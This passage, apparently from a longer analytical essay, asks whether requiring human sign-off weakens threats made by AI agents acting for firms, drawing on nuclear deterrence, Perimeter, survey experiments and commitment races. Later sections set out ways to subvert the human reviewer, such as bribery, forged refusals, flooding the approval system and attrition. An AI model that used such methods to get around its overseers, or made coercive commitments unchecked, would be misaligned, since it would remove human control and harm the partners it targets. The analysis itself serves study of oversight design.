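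Those figures imply that the overall rate of retaliation falls from 25 to about 19 per cent, and the rate against an innocent North Korea from 12.5 to under 6 per cent. Executed threats become rarer and more accurate, while attacks become more common. Something similar could happen at the firm if the reviewer began to expect a signed refusal, approving readily when there was one and hesitating when there wasn't. Partners could then reject the terms by phone to avoid leaving a signed refusal.

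Blaming the wrong party is also worse than missing an offence. In another example, Iran gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but a third of those attacks now appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate against either country, and both attack whenever they can. For a firm trying to find which partner leaked a price list, an agent that names the wrong partner may do more harm than an agent that reports nothing.

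Baliga and colleagues find that the defender does better if it can commit in advance to when it will retaliate. All attackers then attack less often, although the best policy may involve less retaliation after ambiguous evidence. A firm could make a similar commitment by giving its reviewer written criteria, such as approving a suspension whenever the partner has confirmed its refusal by phone.

### More than one reviewer

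A principal could also change the approval rates by adding reviewers. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a military alliance of four countries that vote on whether to retaliate. Each member has one probability of voting to retaliate after a real attack and another after a false alarm. Aambø scores each voting rule as the alliance's rate of warranted retaliation minus its rate of false retaliation, the same subtraction the firm's partner makes.

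Across 14 sets of invented probabilities, giving every member an equal vote scored 0.807 on average, compared with 0.566 for letting one country decide. The best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls a majority although it is half. With that threshold, and excluding one set in which members were almost guessing, the alliance retaliated after 92 per cent of real attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms.

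Aambø calculates from the 92 per cent that an adversary would attack only if its gain from an unpunished attack were more than about 11.5 times the cost of retaliation. This leaves out the false alarms, which could bring retaliation on an adversary that stayed at peace. Including them lowers the figure to 10. The correction is small because the alliance makes few mistakes, but it would matter more for a firm whose agent is wrong about a fifth of the partners that accept.

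Three reviewers like the one who screens out errors would, by majority vote, approve about 99 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones. The difference between refusing and accepting would rise from 8.15 to about 8.7, and the share of accepting partners that lose their access would fall from 4 to 2 per cent. If the firm instead had two reviewers and required both to approve, that share would fall below 1 per cent, but the difference would also fall, to about 8.0.

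These gains assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely in a real alliance. Three reviewers who read the same misleading summary from the agent will probably all make the same mistake. The firm would gain more by having one of them phone the partner.

### Bigger threats and lighter penalties

A threatener can respond to a reluctant reviewer by threatening something worse. In the example with mistakes, the difference under the reluctant reviewer was only 4.3, so the partner refused. If the firm threatened a harm of 12 instead of 10, the difference would be 5.16, the partner would accept, and executed threats would fall from 45 to 2 per cent. But reviewers are likely to be more cautious about more serious harms. If the bigger threat reduced *w* from 0.5 to 0.4, the partner would refuse again, and the partners that were cut off would lose more.

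Baliga and colleagues find that adding a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence in their model, while adding a weaker one can undermine it, because a defender who isn't sure of the facts will be tempted to use the weaker one. A reviewer who can shorten a suspension faces the same temptation. Shortening weakens the threat if the reviewer would otherwise have approved the full suspension, and strengthens it if the reviewer would otherwise have done nothing.

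The model leaves out some good reasons to keep threats small, including the possibility of error. Dixit and colleagues recommend the smallest threat that achieves its purpose, because people and machines make mistakes. They point out that if a threat always worked, it could be any size, since nobody would ever carry it out.

### Partners that misjudge the reviewer

Partners react to the approval rate they expect, which may differ from the real one. Ellsberg considered such estimates so subjective that he called successful blackmail an art. Even people inside one government can disagree widely about a risk. According to Dixit and colleagues, Ellsberg's working group put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, while President Kennedy put it at 1 in 5 when the blockade began.

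If the 100 partners have *H* spread evenly from 0 to 20 and think punishment is certain, 25 refuse. An agent that makes no mistakes then cuts off only 12 or 13 of them if the reviewer approves half the requests. If the partners instead expect the reviewer to approve half the requests, 50 refuse, and the agent cuts off 47 or 48 if the reviewer approves 95 per cent. The agent therefore cuts off the most partners when a firm advertises human review but its reviewer approves nearly everything.

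Keeping the reviewer secret results in the fewest executed threats, but the secret would be hard to keep for long because partners talk to each other and would notice that the firm let half its threats lapse. In Payne's simulated crises, the few nuclear threats that deterred an opponent came from players who had already followed through on earlier ones.

Clifton warns that systems with humans in them may follow rules of thumb that are hard to express as payoffs. A partner might learn that the head of sales never approves a suspension in December, or always approves one after a rude email. The average approval rate would then be a poor guide to any particular dispute.

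Concern for the firm's reputation in later disputes could also raise the approval rate. In the same example, increasing *w* from 0.5 to 1 raises the firm's average gain per threat from 2 to 3.25 once partners have noticed. The agent would still execute a quarter of its threats, but the firm would have more reason to make threats.

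## Whether sign-off weakens deterrence

A firm that relies on threats has an obvious complaint about sign-off. If partners expect the head of sales to relent, more of them will refuse its terms, and more may do things the firm has warned them against, such as reselling parts to a competitor. Military planners have the same worry about who should control retaliation. The objection has three premises:

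1. A threat deters only if the target believes it.
2. If carrying out the threat would cost the threatener something, the target believes it only if the threatener cannot back out.
3. A human reviewer can back out.

It concludes that sign-off weakens deterrence.

Taken literally, the premises imply that a threat never deters anyone if carrying it out would harm the side making it and a human is free to drop it. Yet American presidents have always been free not to retaliate, and nuclear weapons do appear to deter major nuclear attacks on the countries that own them, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction*. The objection is more plausible if it claims only that the easier it is to back out, the less the target believes the threat.

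### The steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash. One driver could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other would see that only one of them could still swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz credit this image to Schelling's work of 1966. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) credits it to Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, who published a year earlier.

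Schelling argued that a party making a threat gains by binding itself to carry it out. A sign-off requirement works against this because the reviewer can still call off the action, and the threatened party knows it.

Brinkmanship gives up only part of that control. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells Schelling's example of two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, there is little reason to believe the threat, since both would die. But a climber who moves closer to the edge makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in to avoid one. A sign-off requirement that works perfectly also rules out this tactic, because the agent can't cut anyone off by accident.

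Leaders have tried other ways to make nuclear threats believable, such as putting missiles on high alert, letting junior commanders launch them, or making threats in public so that backing down would be embarrassing. Each still requires somebody to decide to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer could remove that decision, because it doesn't take the consequences of a nuclear war into account unless programmed to.

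*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes a proposal by two deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, for the United States to build an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen in advance. They argue that new missiles leave a president too little time to decide. Horowitz, interviewed by Field, replies that a country whose weapons can survive an attack can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the first strike would already have landed by then.

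### Perimeter and its duty officers

Lowther and McGiffin mainly worry that the United States would be unable to retaliate, whereas the main objection to sign-off is that the threatener would be unwilling to carry out the threat. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, addressed the first problem. Soviet command was so centralized that an American surprise attack might have prevented any retaliation by killing the leadership. A strict sign-off requirement has the same weakness, because silence counts as refusal, so killing the reviewer would also prevent retaliation.

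Perimeter would pass launch authority down the chain of command if the leadership stopped responding after a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officials, add that leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of a nuclear explosion. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, duty officers in an underground bunker would decide whether to launch.

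According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on Russian nuclear command, the system's command rockets could transmit launch codes for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could launch without action by their own crews. The officers in the bunker would therefore have been the last people able to stop most of the retaliation.

Sources disagree on whether these officers had a choice. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the system enabled thousands of warheads to launch automatically. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, published interviews with Soviet planners that contain directly conflicting testimony. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that the system was in place and that nobody needed to push a button, although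 it was switched on only in a crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, but the Soviet Union never built it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently then chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had told an American interviewer about an automatic launch system that he had helped to stop.

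The evidence favours Surikov. The book chapter also says that planners considered and rejected an automatic launch because they feared nobody could stop the process once it had started. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a review of a history of the arms race, likewise reports that the Soviet Union dropped the fully computerized version and introduced Perimeter in 1985 with "relatively junior duty officers" at the controls. These accounts may share some sources, and the chapter warns that little information about Russian command systems is public.

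According to Kirkus Reviews, Hoffman's book says Soviet commanders feared that the officers might back out because of pangs of conscience, so they pushed for the computerized design. The government had strong reasons to automate retaliation, but it apparently decided that a machine no one could stop was more dangerous than an officer who might refuse to act.

Unlike the firm's head of sales, the duty officers would have been in a bunker with no way to negotiate, and their country would already have been under nuclear attack. The supreme commander also had to have authorized this kind of retaliation earlier in the crisis. A human could still refuse at the last step, but the Soviet Union had set up the process so that refusal was unlikely. How much sign-off reduces credibility therefore depends on who the reviewer is and what they are likely to know and feel when the request arrives.

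Perimeter also provides little evidence about whether automation makes threats more believable, because the Soviet Union kept it secret from the Americans. Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on such systems for much of his career, later called this secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). He argued that a retaliatory system deters only if the adversary knows about it.

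Horowitz and colleagues report a different explanation from former officers. They said Perimeter was meant to assure Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow even if they died, so that they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. Thompson reports in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* that Yarynich praised the system for taking "unique responsibility" away from politicians and the military. A firm can reassure its managers in a similar way without automating anything. A head of sales who knows the firm can still suspend the partner on Monday has less reason to rush the decision on Friday.

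### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the objection with three survey experiments in Britain. They asked people to imagine that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

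In the first study, in September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one of two versions of a scenario. In the human version, Putin would make the final decision about using nuclear weapons. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if they detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the agencies had confirmed the system was switched on.

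The second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought those sentences might have exaggerated the effect, since a real automated system could include a human override. The third study, in October 2024, used the shorter wording with 117 members of Parliament. Because there were so few of them, each MP read both versions, in random order.

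| Effect of automation | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance that Russia launches by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

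In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the human version. But 42 to 47 per cent still supported using missiles or aircraft, depending on the version. In the second study, automation again seemed to make people less willing to defy him, but the difference was not statistically significant.

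The MPs' answers are harder to explain. MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet fewer of them supported defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. If either explanation is right, automation can make a threat more effective without making it more believable.

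Fear of accidents complicates the results for the public. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of an attack by 12.3 points if NATO defied Putin, and raised the perceived chance of a mistaken attack by over 13 points if NATO did what he wanted. A target's reason to give in depends on how much safer that would make it. Automation made both choices look more dangerous by about the same amount, so on these estimates it gave NATO no more reason to give in.

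Even so, more people opposed defying Putin when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of an accident could itself encourage a target to back down. That would make sense if backing down led Russia to switch the system off, but in the scenario Putin doesn't promise this. The respondents may simply have found the automated threat more frightening.

These experiments don't test a sign-off requirement directly. The human in them is Putin, who made the threat himself, whereas a reviewer may have had no part in making the threat. The scenario also assures respondents that the automated system exists and is running, which a real target would have to find out. People answering a survey don't bear the consequences of being wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz defend the use of public samples by citing an analysis of 162 paired experiments, in which politicians and other elites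 generally responded the same way as the public. But the MPs in their own study differed from the public on two of the three questions in the table.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest". A 12-point drop in credibility would change the decision of a partner that was close to undecided about giving in. A partner that thought punishment nearly certain or very unlikely would probably make the same decision anyway.

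The firm could also recover some credibility by stating its threats clearly. In another version of the experiments, Russia's threat was ambiguous, and respondents found it less credible than either explicit threat. A message saying that the agent will ask the head of sales on Friday to suspend the partner's access is probably more convincing than a vague warning of consequences from an agent that needs nobody's approval.

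### Reviewers who would rather pay than back down

The MPs' estimate of 39 per cent is evidence against the claim that, when carrying out a threat would also hurt the threatener, people believe it only if the threatener can't back out. In the human version, Putin could have changed his mind at any time and carrying out the threat would have risked nuclear retaliation, but the MPs still thought there was a substantial chance he would do it.

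In the ultimatum game described earlier, people typically reject unfair splits at their own expense. This shows why the target of a threat might be right to take it seriously even if a human must still approve carrying it out. A proposer who expects a low offer to be rejected will offer more, even though the other player remains free to accept.

An angry owner might carry out a threat that an agent would drop after recalculating the firm's payoffs, so requiring human sign-off could make the threat more credible. Removing humans does not guarantee credibility. In Payne's simulated crises, opponents defied most of the AI players' explicit threats, even though no human could have called off those threats.

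The comparison with ultimatum games works best when the reviewer feels personally wronged and pays for the punishment, as the owner of a small firm would. A compliance officer who has never met the partner neither feels wronged nor bears the loss. The stakes also matter, because the Soviet commanders who worried about pangs of conscience were asking people to help kill millions. For most commercial threats, the firm can decide how credible to make the threat by choosing who reviews it. Appointing the owner would keep the threat more credible, but the owner would also be more likely to approve a suspension out of anger.

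People follow through on threats out of principle as well as anger. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. It may sacrifice some lives now but gain a reputation that saves more later. They add that people often make such choices as a matter of principle. A threat from a reviewer known to have strong principles about broken contracts would be quite credible to a partner that had broken one.

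### Proving that nobody can step in

In a game of chicken, a driver can show that he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that this is hard to do with software. If a state automated its threats but couldn't prove that it had, it would lose the ability to change course, and its adversary would be no more likely to yield.

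The Soviet Union tested Perimeter in November 1984. Blair writes that American intelligence tracked two missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what appeared to be an unremarkable test. The Americans learned little even from a working demonstration, because they didn't know what they were watching.

In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state would be very unlikely to show an adversary its launch software, since the adversary might find a weakness in it. Targets also know that leaders dislike giving up control, and that a state could get some of the benefits of automation by falsely claiming to have it. Announcing the claim publicly would make it more believable, because the state's later threats would lose credibility if the lie were exposed. The target's spies might also confirm the claim. But the target would usually still have some doubt, so it would have to weigh the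 chance that a human would refuse to launch against the chance that the automated system doesn't exist.

AI agents could eventually make this easier if they can inspect one another's workings, as Clifton expects. Hammond and colleagues add that one agent could run another's code many times to see what it would do. They also mention cryptographic methods for checking that a particular program produced a particular output. But mutual code inspection has no practical applications yet, and researchers have not yet studied these simulations among real agents with competing interests.

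Besides inspecting the agent, the firm's partner needs to know whether somebody at the firm could restore the partner's access soon after a suspension. If somebody could, an automatic suspension commits the firm to very little, and the partner may refuse the firm's demand and wait for it to relent. Requiring approval beforehand then reduces the firm's credibility only a little further, since the firm could already change its mind afterwards.

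Sign-off reduces a threat's credibility most when nobody can undo the harm, as with a missile launch or the publication of a trade secret, because approval is then the last chance to back out. These are also the threats where a mistake does the most damage.

### Protection that does not depend on punishment

A firm that fears being cheated can protect itself without threatening anyone. It can ask for payment in advance, limit how many parts a customer may order, or require a password to see its prices. These measures are forms of denial, so they need no sign-off, and they work even if no one at the firm is willing to punish a cheat.

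Denial also has to be believable. The customer must believe that the lock works, whereas with punishment it must believe that the firm would accept a loss to hurt it. Based on earlier research into aerial bombing, Schwartz and Horowitz think nuclear threats of denial may also be more likely to succeed than threats of punishment.

The firm could also use penalties that both sides have agreed to, such as a late fee, which its agent can charge without approval. The partner has good reason to believe the agent will charge the fee, since the firm gains money from it. A firm with well-written contracts may need very few threats that would harm the firm itself if carried out.

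Some wrongs are still hard to block or price. If a partner has legitimate access to a confidential price list, the firm can't easily stop it from passing the list to a competitor, and may have to rely on threatening to end the relationship. Denial is also of little use for compellence, which means getting a partner to act. The firm can block a partner from using its ordering system, but it can't make the partner sign a new contract by blocking it.

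### Threats that ought to fail

The objection so far depends on the assumption that credible threats are good. That is reasonable for a threat to retaliate against an attack, but in the Estonia scenario Russia uses its threat to keep territory it has just invaded. If automation makes NATO more willing to back down, Russia gains and Estonia loses its independence. A rule that made such threats less credible would be useful.

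Human control may already weaken offensive threats more than defensive ones. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2017 book in which the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything but self-defence. They concluded that nuclear blackmail fails because targets don't believe the threats. Other scholars think states can make offensive nuclear threats credible, for example by deliberately raising the risk of war. But if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, automation would add the most credibility to offensive threats, which targets now rightly doubt.

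The firm's demand for better terms is much milder than a nuclear threat, but resembles one in that the firm gains only what the partner loses. If sign-off makes the threat fail and the firm stops making it, nobody else is worse off. But if sign-off stops the firm from deterring a partner that would leak its prices, the firm suffers a leak that a believable threat would have prevented.

A good reviewer can treat a breach of contract differently from a refusal to accept new terms. For example, the head of sales might announce that she will approve suspending a partner for the first but not the second. Partners would then have reason to keep their contracts but could negotiate without fear of suspension. This depends on partners trusting her to apply the distinction, and on the firm not pressing her to treat refusals as breaches.

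Extortionists won't voluntarily adopt a rule requiring human sign-off. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the files after payment, and an automated agent might make both the promise and the threat more reliable. Victims benefit only if someone else can impose limits, for instance by controlling where people can deploy AI agents. Meanwhile, a law-abiding firm that adopts sign-off gives up some of its power to deter.

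### The race to commit first

Hammond and colleagues write that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents. A threatener can gain more by removing human review when targets think the reviewer might stop the threat from being carried out.

If both sides have this incentive, each may try to commit first. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race. Suppose the firm's agent can bind itself to cut off the partner unless the partner accepts new terms, and the partner's agent can bind itself to reject any new terms. If the firm's agent commits first and the partner's agent sees this, the partner does best to accept, and the firm gains 5. If the partner's agent commits first, the firm's agent sees that a threat would fail and doesn't make one.

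Each side therefore wants to commit earlier. The firm's agent might commit on the Monday before the deadline, so the partner's agent commits the week before. The firm could respond by building the commitment into its agent before deploying it. But an agent that commits in March lacks the information to tell what a fair price will be in October. If both agents commit before either can see what the other has done, they end up in the same position as Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed in the post, and they get there much faster.

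Hammond and colleagues warn that in larger networks, commitments by a few agents could set off others. For example, the firm's suspension might cause the partner to miss a delivery, which automatically triggers a penalty from the partner's customer. The customer's agent might then cancel an order with someone else. This could happen even if nobody who set up these commitments intended the combined result.

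A firm that requires sign-off will usually lose a race of this kind, because its agent has to wait for a person's approval before committing the firm to a punishment. In the supply dispute, losing does little harm, because the partner commits to the existing terms, the firm makes no threat, and both sides end up with 0. The firm can also still refuse the other side's demands without approval, since refusing isn't coercive. The rule hurts the firm more if the partner's agent can do real damage, for example by withholding payment for parts it has already received until the firm cuts its prices. The firm may then have to go to court, whereas a competitor without the rule would retaliate immediately, and a few such cases might persuade the firm to drop the rule.

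Hammond and colleagues suggest deciding which commitments people may give to AI agents, and in which areas, before these agents become widespread. They also recommend research into agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change, and into identifiers that would let others check an agent's past behavior. An agent could use such a record to build a reputation for ruthlessness as well as for honesty. But to be known as ruthless, it would have to keep carrying out punishments that also harm it and avoid being punished in turn, which will often be harder than installing a commitment device.

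Schwartz and Horowitz propose banning automated nuclear launch by treaty and imposing economic sanctions on states that build such systems. They admit that verifying compliance might be impossible. However, a state that wants to coerce others with an automated system has to convince them that it exists, which would give them evidence that the state had broken the treaty. A state could more easily hide a system meant to reassure its own leaders, like Perimeter, but it could not use the system to coerce adversaries while keeping it secret.

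## Pressure on the person who must approve

If the partner knows that the head of sales must approve any suspension, it can try to prevent one by pressuring her. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure human oversight of AI* that human oversight gives attackers a new way to interfere with an AI system, through methods that include bribery and coercion. Their analysis is conceptual. No published study appears to have tested what happens when someone pressures the people who approve an AI agent's actions, so the evidence has to come from bargaining theory and older institutions, such as courts.

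### How someone could get at the reviewer

A bribe changes what the reviewer personally gains from the decision. Accepting the new terms costs the partner 5, so if it were sure a bribe would work, it would rather pay the head of sales any amount below 5. She might accept far less, since she doesn't bear the firm's losses herself. She would also have a respectable excuse for turning down the suspension, because doing so saves the firm 2 once the partner has refused.

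Someone who fails to bribe a reviewer may threaten them instead. In the mid-1980s, Colombian drug traffickers intimidated, assaulted or murdered dozens of judges and prosecutors whom they could not bribe, according to Nagle's *Columbia's Faceless Justice* (2000). Threatening a reviewer also raises the stakes of a dispute, which is why Clifton singled out threats against what human overseers value. The firm and its partner are arguing about money, but a threat to the head of sales might target her children.

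The partner could instead appeal to the reviewer's conscience by telling her that a suspension would put 40 people out of work. She should know this if it is true, but the partners with the most to lose will usually have the most moving stories. In the earlier example, a partner that would lose 20 yields as long as the reviewer approves more than a quarter of requests. If its appeals reduce the approval rate in its own case to a fifth, it expects to lose only 4 by refusing, so it refuses. The firm's threat then stops working on the partners that a suspension would hurt most.

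A deceived reviewer is still free to decide, but she relies on false facts. The partner might forge an acceptance and date it Thursday, or a competitor might forge a refusal. Unlike a reviewer who has been threatened, she can't report the pressure because she doesn't know about it.

An attacker could also make the reviewer unreachable, for example by flooding the approval system with traffic. Because a missing response counts as refusal, this can normally only delay or prevent a punishment. But if the firm has named a deputy, an attacker who expects the deputy to be more willing to approve can block the reviewer so that the request goes to the deputy.

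Finally, an attacker can wear the reviewer down. The partner might answer every request for approval with a complaint to the reviewer's boss and a letter from a lawyer. ILAC's *Judicial Security* (2022), a discussion paper that covers Colombia, Guatemala and Mexico, describes how complaints against judges lower their morale over time and leave them with legal bills. Someone who wants an approval could provoke one dispute after another until the reviewer stops reading the requests. Reviewers get tired even when nobody is attacking them, but an attacker can choose when it happens. AI could make such campaigns easier to run, and Hammond and colleagues list "social engineering at scale" among the security risks of systems with many agents.

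### Pressure to refuse and pressure to approve

The target usually wants the reviewer to refuse, so its pressure lowers the warranted approval rate, *w*. It also lowers the mistaken approval rate, *m*, because a partner that accepted the terms but faces suspension by mistake has just as much reason to apply pressure.

A third party may want the reviewer to approve. Suppose a rival parts maker would win the partner's business if the firm cut the partner off. The rival gains most from interfering when the partner has accepted, because the firm and the partner would otherwise keep trading. Its pressure therefore mainly raises *m*.

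The table below uses the earlier example with mistakes and starts from the reviewer who screens out errors. In the last row, the rival's forgeries also cause the agent to wrongly report 60 per cent of acceptances as refusals, up from 20 per cent.

| Pressure | *w* | *m* | Expected harm after refusing | Expected harm after accepting | Partner's choice | Executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
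| None | 0.95 | 0.2 | 8.55 | 0.40 | Accepts | 4% |
| Partner blocks half of all approvals | 0.475 | 0.1 | 4.28 | 0.20 | Refuses | 43% |
| Rival gets more false reports approved | 0.95 | 0.8 | 8.55 | 1.60 | Accepts | 16% |
| Rival also forges refusals | 0.95 | 0.8 | 8.55 | 4.80 | Refuses | 86% |

When the partner's pressure blocks half of all approvals, the partner refuses, because accepting would mean giving up 5 to reduce its expected harm by only about 4.1. The agent then carries out ten times as many threats as it would without the pressure, even though the partner was trying to avoid punishment. The partner is still better off, with an expected loss of 4.28 compared with 5.40 if it accepted under an honest reviewer.

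Pressure that works less than about 39 per cent of the time would not change the partner's choice. Above that level, executed threats fall back below 4 per cent only if the pressure works more than 95 per cent of the time or the firm stops making threats. The firm has reason to stop, since it loses about 0.86 per threat when half of all approvals are blocked.

The rival's pressure weakens the firm's assurance rather than its threat. In the last row, the partner is quite likely to lose its access even if it accepts, so accepting is no longer worth losing 5. A rival that wants a conflict can therefore cause one without coercing the partner.

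### When needing permission is an advantage

Negotiators often say they would love to agree but their boss won't let them. Schelling gives the example of an agent whose board has authorized at most $16,000 for a house and can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, arguing for a higher price is pointless.

The political scientist Putnam (1988) developed this idea into a theory of two-level games. A negotiator bargains at one table with the other side and at another with their own side, which must ratify any deal. A negotiator's win-set is the set of deals their own side would ratify, and agreement is possible only if the two negotiators' win-sets overlap. During the Panama Canal negotiations, for example, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

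Suppose the firm is negotiating to sell a part to the partner. The partner's board would ratify any price up to 104, and the firm's board would ratify any price of 98 or more. If the firm's board raises its minimum to 101, it rules out the lowest prices and the firm can expect a better deal. If it raises its minimum to 105, no deal is possible. Putnam blames this kind of deadlock for the failure of talks between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands War.

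Requiring approval helps whichever side prefers the outcome when approval isn't given. If the agent needs approval to cut a price, the firm can more easily refuse demands for a lower one, because the price stays where it is without approval. But the firm's threats are weaker if the agent needs approval to carry them out, since the partner keeps its access until someone approves.

A sign-off requirement covers only coercive actions, so it doesn't give the firm even the first advantage. An agent that needs approval to suspend a customer but can offer discounts on its own is in a poor bargaining position. The firm could also require approval for discounts above a certain size, or narrow what the agent may discuss. Schelling notes that negotiators who may talk only about tariffs on cheese and cars are hard to extort with a threat about some other tariff.

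Requiring another person's consent can strengthen a threat if that person is keener to punish than the negotiator. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks until the officials can no longer prevent a strike. He also notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A reviewer strengthens a threat in this way only if the partner thinks the reviewer is more willing to punish than the rest of the firm.

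Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for a negotiator's failure to keep a promise because their own side won't ratify it. An agent that needs sign-off to cut a partner's access may likewise be unable to carry out its threat to do so. It needs nobody's approval to leave the access on if the partner accepts its terms, so the partner may trust that assurance more than the threat.

Schelling also saw that the other side could negotiate with a third party directly. Suppose a house buyer bets someone $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer that person a modest sum to cancel the bet. In Schelling's words, the bet serves to "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". Putnam adds that a negotiator may find silent allies on the other side. German unions, for instance, might welcome foreign pressure on their own government to spend more. If the head of sales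 earns commission on what the partner buys, she might welcome the partner's pressure too. Limiting the agent's authority protects the firm only if the person who holds the rest of it is harder to reach or persuade than the agent.

### Anonymous judges in Colombia and Peru

*Concealing Justices or Concealing Injustice?* (Pahl, 1993) cites a study by the Andean Commission of Jurists that counted 515 cases of violence against Colombian judges and lawyers between 1979 and 1991, including 329 murders or attempted murders. About 1,600 of the country's 4,500 judges had received threats against themselves or their families. Of the 240 cases with a known source, paramilitary groups were responsible for 80, drug traffickers for 58, and agents of the state for 48.

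The government responded by trying drug and terrorism cases in special courts with anonymous judges. The judges sat behind two-way mirrors, spoke through voice distorters and put a number on their rulings instead of a signature. The Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Justice Behind the Two-Way Mirror* (1991) describes an interview in Cali in which a deep, metallic voice turned out to belong to two young women. They said it didn't matter if traffickers learned who the judges were, as long as the traffickers couldn't find out which judge had which case.

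The conviction rate rose from about 10 per cent in ordinary courts to 70 per cent in the special ones, and the commission found that threats against judges fell by 80 per cent. Anonymity alone can't explain the higher conviction rate, because the special courts also denied bail and stopped defence lawyers from cross-examining witnesses. The Los Angeles Times reported that most of the early cases involved middlemen and hired killers, and that the courts had not yet tried a cartel leader.

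The fall in threats is also hard to interpret. Pahl gives equal credit to the 1991 constitution, which banned the extradition of Colombians and brought left-wing groups into politics. Traffickers had attacked judges largely to prevent extradition, so some may have stopped because they had got what they wanted. Likewise, if a firm's reviewer never hears from angry partners, the firm should check whether she ever approves a suspension.

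Anonymity didn't protect the judges completely. In September 1992, gunmen in Medellín killed an anonymous judge and her three bodyguards outside her home. Years later, other judges feared revenge because the criminals they had convicted knew or would soon learn their identities, according to *Colombia's 'Faceless Judges' Fear Revenge As Names Go Public*, a news story reposted by the Media Awareness Project.

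Peru introduced anonymous courts for terrorism cases in 1992, after President Alberto Fujimori had purged the judiciary. The judges' identities were hidden from defendants but known to the government, which controlled their careers. Human Rights Watch's *Presumption of Guilt* (1996) includes defence lawyers' account of pressure to approve. The lawyers said that after newspapers reported that released terrorists were active in a poor neighbourhood, the courts received instructions to tighten up their verdicts, and convictions rose dramatically.

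Human Rights Watch estimated that at least 500 innocent people were in prison. A 1994 census had counted 5,003 prisoners charged with or convicted of terrorism or treason, so about one in ten was probably innocent. Torture, false accusations and judges with little experience of criminal cases caused many of these errors. The judges' anonymity made the errors harder to correct, because nobody could identify a careless judge. Defence lawyers told of a visitor to a Lima prison who went through the wrong door, ended up on the judges' side of the mirror and saw that their seats were empty while a lawyer pleaded his client's case on the other side.

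Peru abolished its anonymous courts in October 1997. By then it had released more than 300 people they had convicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peru Frees 83 Unjustly Jailed for Terrorism*.

A firm's reviewer is only loosely comparable to a judge. If a head of sales gives in, a customer stays connected to an ordering system, which is less serious than a judge freeing a murderer. She is also much less likely to face violence, and the police would probably help her if she did, whereas in Colombia only 2.1 per cent of the attacks on judges and lawyers led to a criminal sentence. But her boss can replace her, while judges usually have some legal protection from dismissal. For most firms, Peru's experience of pressure from above may therefore be more relevant than Colombia's experience of pressure from outside.

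### Ransom bans and two-person rules

A ban on paying ransom is meant to make kidnapping unprofitable by preventing the people who care most about the victim from paying. Schelling suggested, as a "perhaps impractical" idea, that the law could require the authorities to confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to negotiate with. Measuring whether a real ban works would be hard, because families who pay illegally have reason to hide it.

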